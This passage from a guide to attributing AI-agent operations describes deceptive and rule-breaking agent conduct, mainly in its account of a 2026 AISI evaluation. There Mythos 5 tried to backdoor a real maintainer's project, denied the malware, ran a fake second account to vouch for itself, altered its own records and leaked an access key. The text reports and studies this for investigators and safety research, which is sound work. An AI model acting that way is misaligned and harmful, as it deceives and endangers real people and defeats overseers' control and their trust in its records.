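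An incident may well have been staged, because a dramatic story about a rogue agent can attract customers or investors. One person interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues gave Moltbook's marketing as an example. Their paper advises investigators to treat AI companies as interested parties, even when the companies publish safety findings.

Three experts who advised Bollinger and colleagues all considered output the best guide to telling an autonomous AI system's behaviour from a person's. An agent may do far more work than the task needs, or use great skill for a trivial purpose. For example, a human attacker might disguise one part of a program, where an agent would disguise all of it. These signs may help show that an agent did the work, but they are much weaker evidence that nobody asked for it, because an agent can be just as thorough when it is following orders.

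Even an agent that had escaped its deployer would have a history, since somebody built its model and set up the agent. Bollinger and colleagues expect this history to be easiest to trace soon after an escape and harder to trace as the agent acquires servers of its own.

### The maintainer and the government test

The best-documented case of deception that nobody ordered comes from a July 2026 cyber evaluation at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs, 17 of them taken by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

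In the most serious run, the agent was supposed to break into a simulated company network. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), it searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found an unrelated software project whose name matched a keyword. That project led it to a second developer, who also had no connection with the test. The agent decided that malicious code in that developer's software would eventually get it into the simulated network.

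The agent offered the project's maintainer a bug fix with malware hidden inside. When a member of the public warned about the malware, the agent denied it. A second account then vouched for the code, and the first account thanked it for its "independent verification" (Willison, 2026, quoting AISI's technical report). The maintainer refused the code.

| What the maintainer could have known | What only AISI's logs showed |
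|---|---|
| A stranger had offered a bug fix that contained malware | The agent had chosen the project because of a coincidence |
| A second account defended the code soon after the warning | The same agent ran both accounts and delayed the second comment so that it would look independent |
| The stranger had rewritten earlier changes | The agent had considered starting again under a new identity |
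| Unknown people were sending emails in support of the code | Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone |

The maintainer had enough evidence to reject the code and to suspect that the two accounts were linked. A single agent wrote both accounts' opinions, so their agreement was another case of two clues with one cause. But nothing in the discussion pointed to a government institute, and a human criminal would have been a far more obvious suspect. As in the Hugging Face case, the victim and the deployer each had only part of the evidence. AISI noticed the problem when its security staff detected unusual data leaving a test machine, then worked with GitHub to notify the people the agent had contacted.

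Another part of the incident could have misled an outside investigator. The Hacker News reports that one agent deliberately published an access key for a GitHub account, and that agents in three other runs, one of which used OpenAI's model, found and used it. The first agent also left the others a note on etiquette. Investigators usually treat a shared key as strong evidence of a single operation. Here the agents had the same deployer, but nobody had organised their cooperation, and someone else's agent could also have found the key.

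AISI's findings support two of the four explanations. The conditions were unusual, because AISI had allowed internet access, switched off the vendors' cyber safeguards and, in some runs, misconfigured the task so that it seemed impossible to solve within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even in runs with the correct instructions, which suggests misalignment as well.

It is harder to tell whether the agent understood that its targets were real. AISI's first analysis relied on summaries of the model's reasoning, which contained statements supporting both answers. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues had access to the full reasoning and also ran an experiment. They took the agent's notes from just before it submitted the malicious code, inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside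 the test, and had Mythos 5 continue from the altered notes in a simulation.

Mythos 5 attacked every time, even with all 16 additions. But once about four had been added, it usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the notes also contained an explicit order not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning". For example, it often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The experiment took place in a simulation, so it can't establish exactly what happened in July. The independent organisation METR has yet to review the incident.

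An investigator should give little weight to an agent's account of its own beliefs. The agent may have logged that the target was simulated or that it was real, but neither entry shows whether anybody ordered the attack.

### How investigators blame the wrong party

A common error is to blame whoever benefits. On 19 August 2024, at least 37 accounts on X posted similar messages in support of Linda Reynolds, a former Australian defence minister who was suing a former employee for defamation. Thomas (2024) reports in *Generative AI Will Increase Misinformation About Disinformation* that some users then speculated that Reynolds had paid for the posts, and a small news outlet offered $5,000 for proof of who had paid. Other media suggested that a foreign state was responsible, and Reynolds's lawyer told the court that one might be targeting her.

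The same posts had produced two opposite theories, that Reynolds was the client and that she was the victim. When Thomas looked at the accounts' other posts, neither theory held up. The network commented on all sorts of news from Australia, Canada and the United States, and took both sides in politics. One account posed as a woman from Los Angeles in one post and a Canadian in the next. Many of the accounts followed cryptocurrency promoters, so Thomas thinks somebody probably built them to sell as fake followers and used AI-written posts to make them look real.

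That motive is an inference too, but it explains the whole network, whereas the other theories explained only the posts that had made the news. An investigator should sample from all of a network's posts before asking who gains. Thomas suggests that a state is a more plausible suspect when accounts systematically share its propaganda, or when a long and expensive campaign has a clear political aim and no commercial one. Agents weaken the second sign, because a long campaign no longer has to be expensive.

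Another error is to accept a deployer's claim that "it was an experiment" without supporting evidence. A guilty deployer is about as likely to say this as an innocent one, so the claim has a likelihood ratio near 1. Better evidence includes a dated protocol, limits on the agents' actions, a plan for measuring results and a quick warning to those affected. AISI could produce logs of its test and told GitHub what had happened, while IntelEye's co-founder conceded that his firm should have informed the platforms. In a fraud, investigators can also check whether the supposed researcher returned the victims' money.

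Even if the explanation is true, the experiment still had a deployer, whom investigators can name.

Investigators can also mistake missing human traces for proof of autonomy. One expert in Bollinger and colleagues' paper expected a rogue agent to leave no record of buying passwords or tools from criminals, because it could do everything itself. But a careful deployer may leave no such record either. Suppose investigators would find no human traces in 95% of operations that nobody directed and in 70% of well-hidden operations that somebody did. Finding no traces would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. If the odds that nobody directed the operation were 1 to 100 beforehand, they would rise to about 1 to 74. In a scam, investigators should also check whether anyone has spent the proceeds before deciding that nobody was in charge.

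Someone may have planted the evidence. Suppose a scam agent's notes contain the wallet address of a rival ring. If whoever is behind the scam would plant such an address one time in twenty, there is at least a 5% chance of finding it even if the rival is innocent. The clue therefore can't multiply the odds that the rival is responsible by more than 20, however damning it looks. Agents make planting evidence easier and probably more common, which lowers this limit.

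Tracing the money may help investigators expose an attempt to frame a rival. Anyone can send stolen coins to the rival's public address, but only someone with the private key can spend them. Payments from that wallet to the rival's known suppliers are therefore much better evidence of the rival's involvement than deposits into it.

### Responsibility without an order

Finding the deployer doesn't settle who is to blame. Nobody disputes that AISI deployed the agent that deceived the maintainer, but a lawyer could still argue about how much responsibility lies with AISI for giving the agent open internet access and how much with Anthropic for its model.

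Fraud normally requires intent, so a prosecutor has to prove that the defendant knowingly deceived somebody. Suppose a deployer tells an agent to raise money for a real charity, and the agent invents a dying child because this brings in more donations. The deployer probably lacks the necessary intent at first. If he reads the messages and lets the agent continue, his position is much worse. Some offences also cover recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk.

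Negligence doesn't require intent. A victim generally has to show that the deployer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused foreseeable harm. After the incidents of 2026, a deployer who gives an agent open internet access and never checks on it will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen deception. Lawyers disagree about whether victims should have to prove carelessness at all. Under strict liability, the deployer would pay for the harm even after taking every reasonable precaution.

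Proof may be difficult under any of these rules. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that an autonomous system can create and alter the records that investigators would use as evidence. AISI's agent edited its earlier public activity to look harmless. Lawyers will therefore want copies that the agent couldn't change, such as the platform's logs or emails on the victim's computer.

Attributing an operation to a state usually starts with the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. A state is responsible for its officials' conduct even when they exceed their instructions, so a ministry that runs agents itself would struggle to deny responsibility for them. A private contractor's conduct counts as the state's if the contractor acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

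The main disagreement is over how much control a state must have over a group for the group's acts to be attributed to it. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice required effective control of the particular operation, and it reaffirmed this test in 2007. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test in the 1999 Tadić case, holding that overall control of an organised armed group was enough.

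Suppose a state hires a firm to campaign against the mine, and the firm's AI agents start blackmailing the mine's employees without being told to. Under the stricter test, the blackmail would probably not count as the state's act. The looser test might cover it, if a court were willing to extend a rule about armed groups to a marketing firm. The courts that set these tests were not considering AI agents. To be legally responsible, the state must also have broken an international obligation, and lawyers disagree about when propaganda does that.

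### Wording a finding

A finding should state each claim separately, with its own confidence level and the evidence for it. The examples below use invented cases. The first is a strong finding about a romance scam:

> Investigators attribute the 120 persona accounts to Company A with very high confidence (90–95%). The server that ran the agents held the accounts' passwords and their private messages to 14 victims. The victims' phones contained copies of the same messages. Company A paid for the server from the bank account that received the victims' money. Investigators found no sign of an outside client. They have not established which of the company's two directors instructed the agents.

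The last sentence keeps a strong claim about the organisation from turning into an accusation against a particular person. In the mine case, the evidence supports only a partial finding:

Company B, a political marketing firm, probably ran the 300 accounts (high confidence, 70–79%). A leaked invoice indicates that the firm had a client but does not name the client. Investigators put the probability that a foreign state ordered the campaign between 20% and 52%, depending on their starting assumptions, so they do not name a sponsor. The posts repeat a state news agency's arguments and idioms, but investigators count these as one clue because the agents copied both from the same articles.

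A negative finding is easy to misread. "Investigators could not identify anyone" describes the limits of a search, while "nobody ordered it" is a claim about the operation and needs evidence of its own, such as the university's protocol. The wording should make clear which one the investigators mean:

> The 40 accounts probably belong to one operation (high confidence, 60–70%), because they posted at the same minutes past the hour for six weeks and unrelated accounts did not. Investigators could not identify the deployer or determine whether anyone ordered the posts. Two model vendors found no matching sessions, but the agents may have used a private model. The platform did not provide login records. The lack of human traces does not show that the agents acted alone. Payment records for the phone numbers used to verify the accounts could change this finding.
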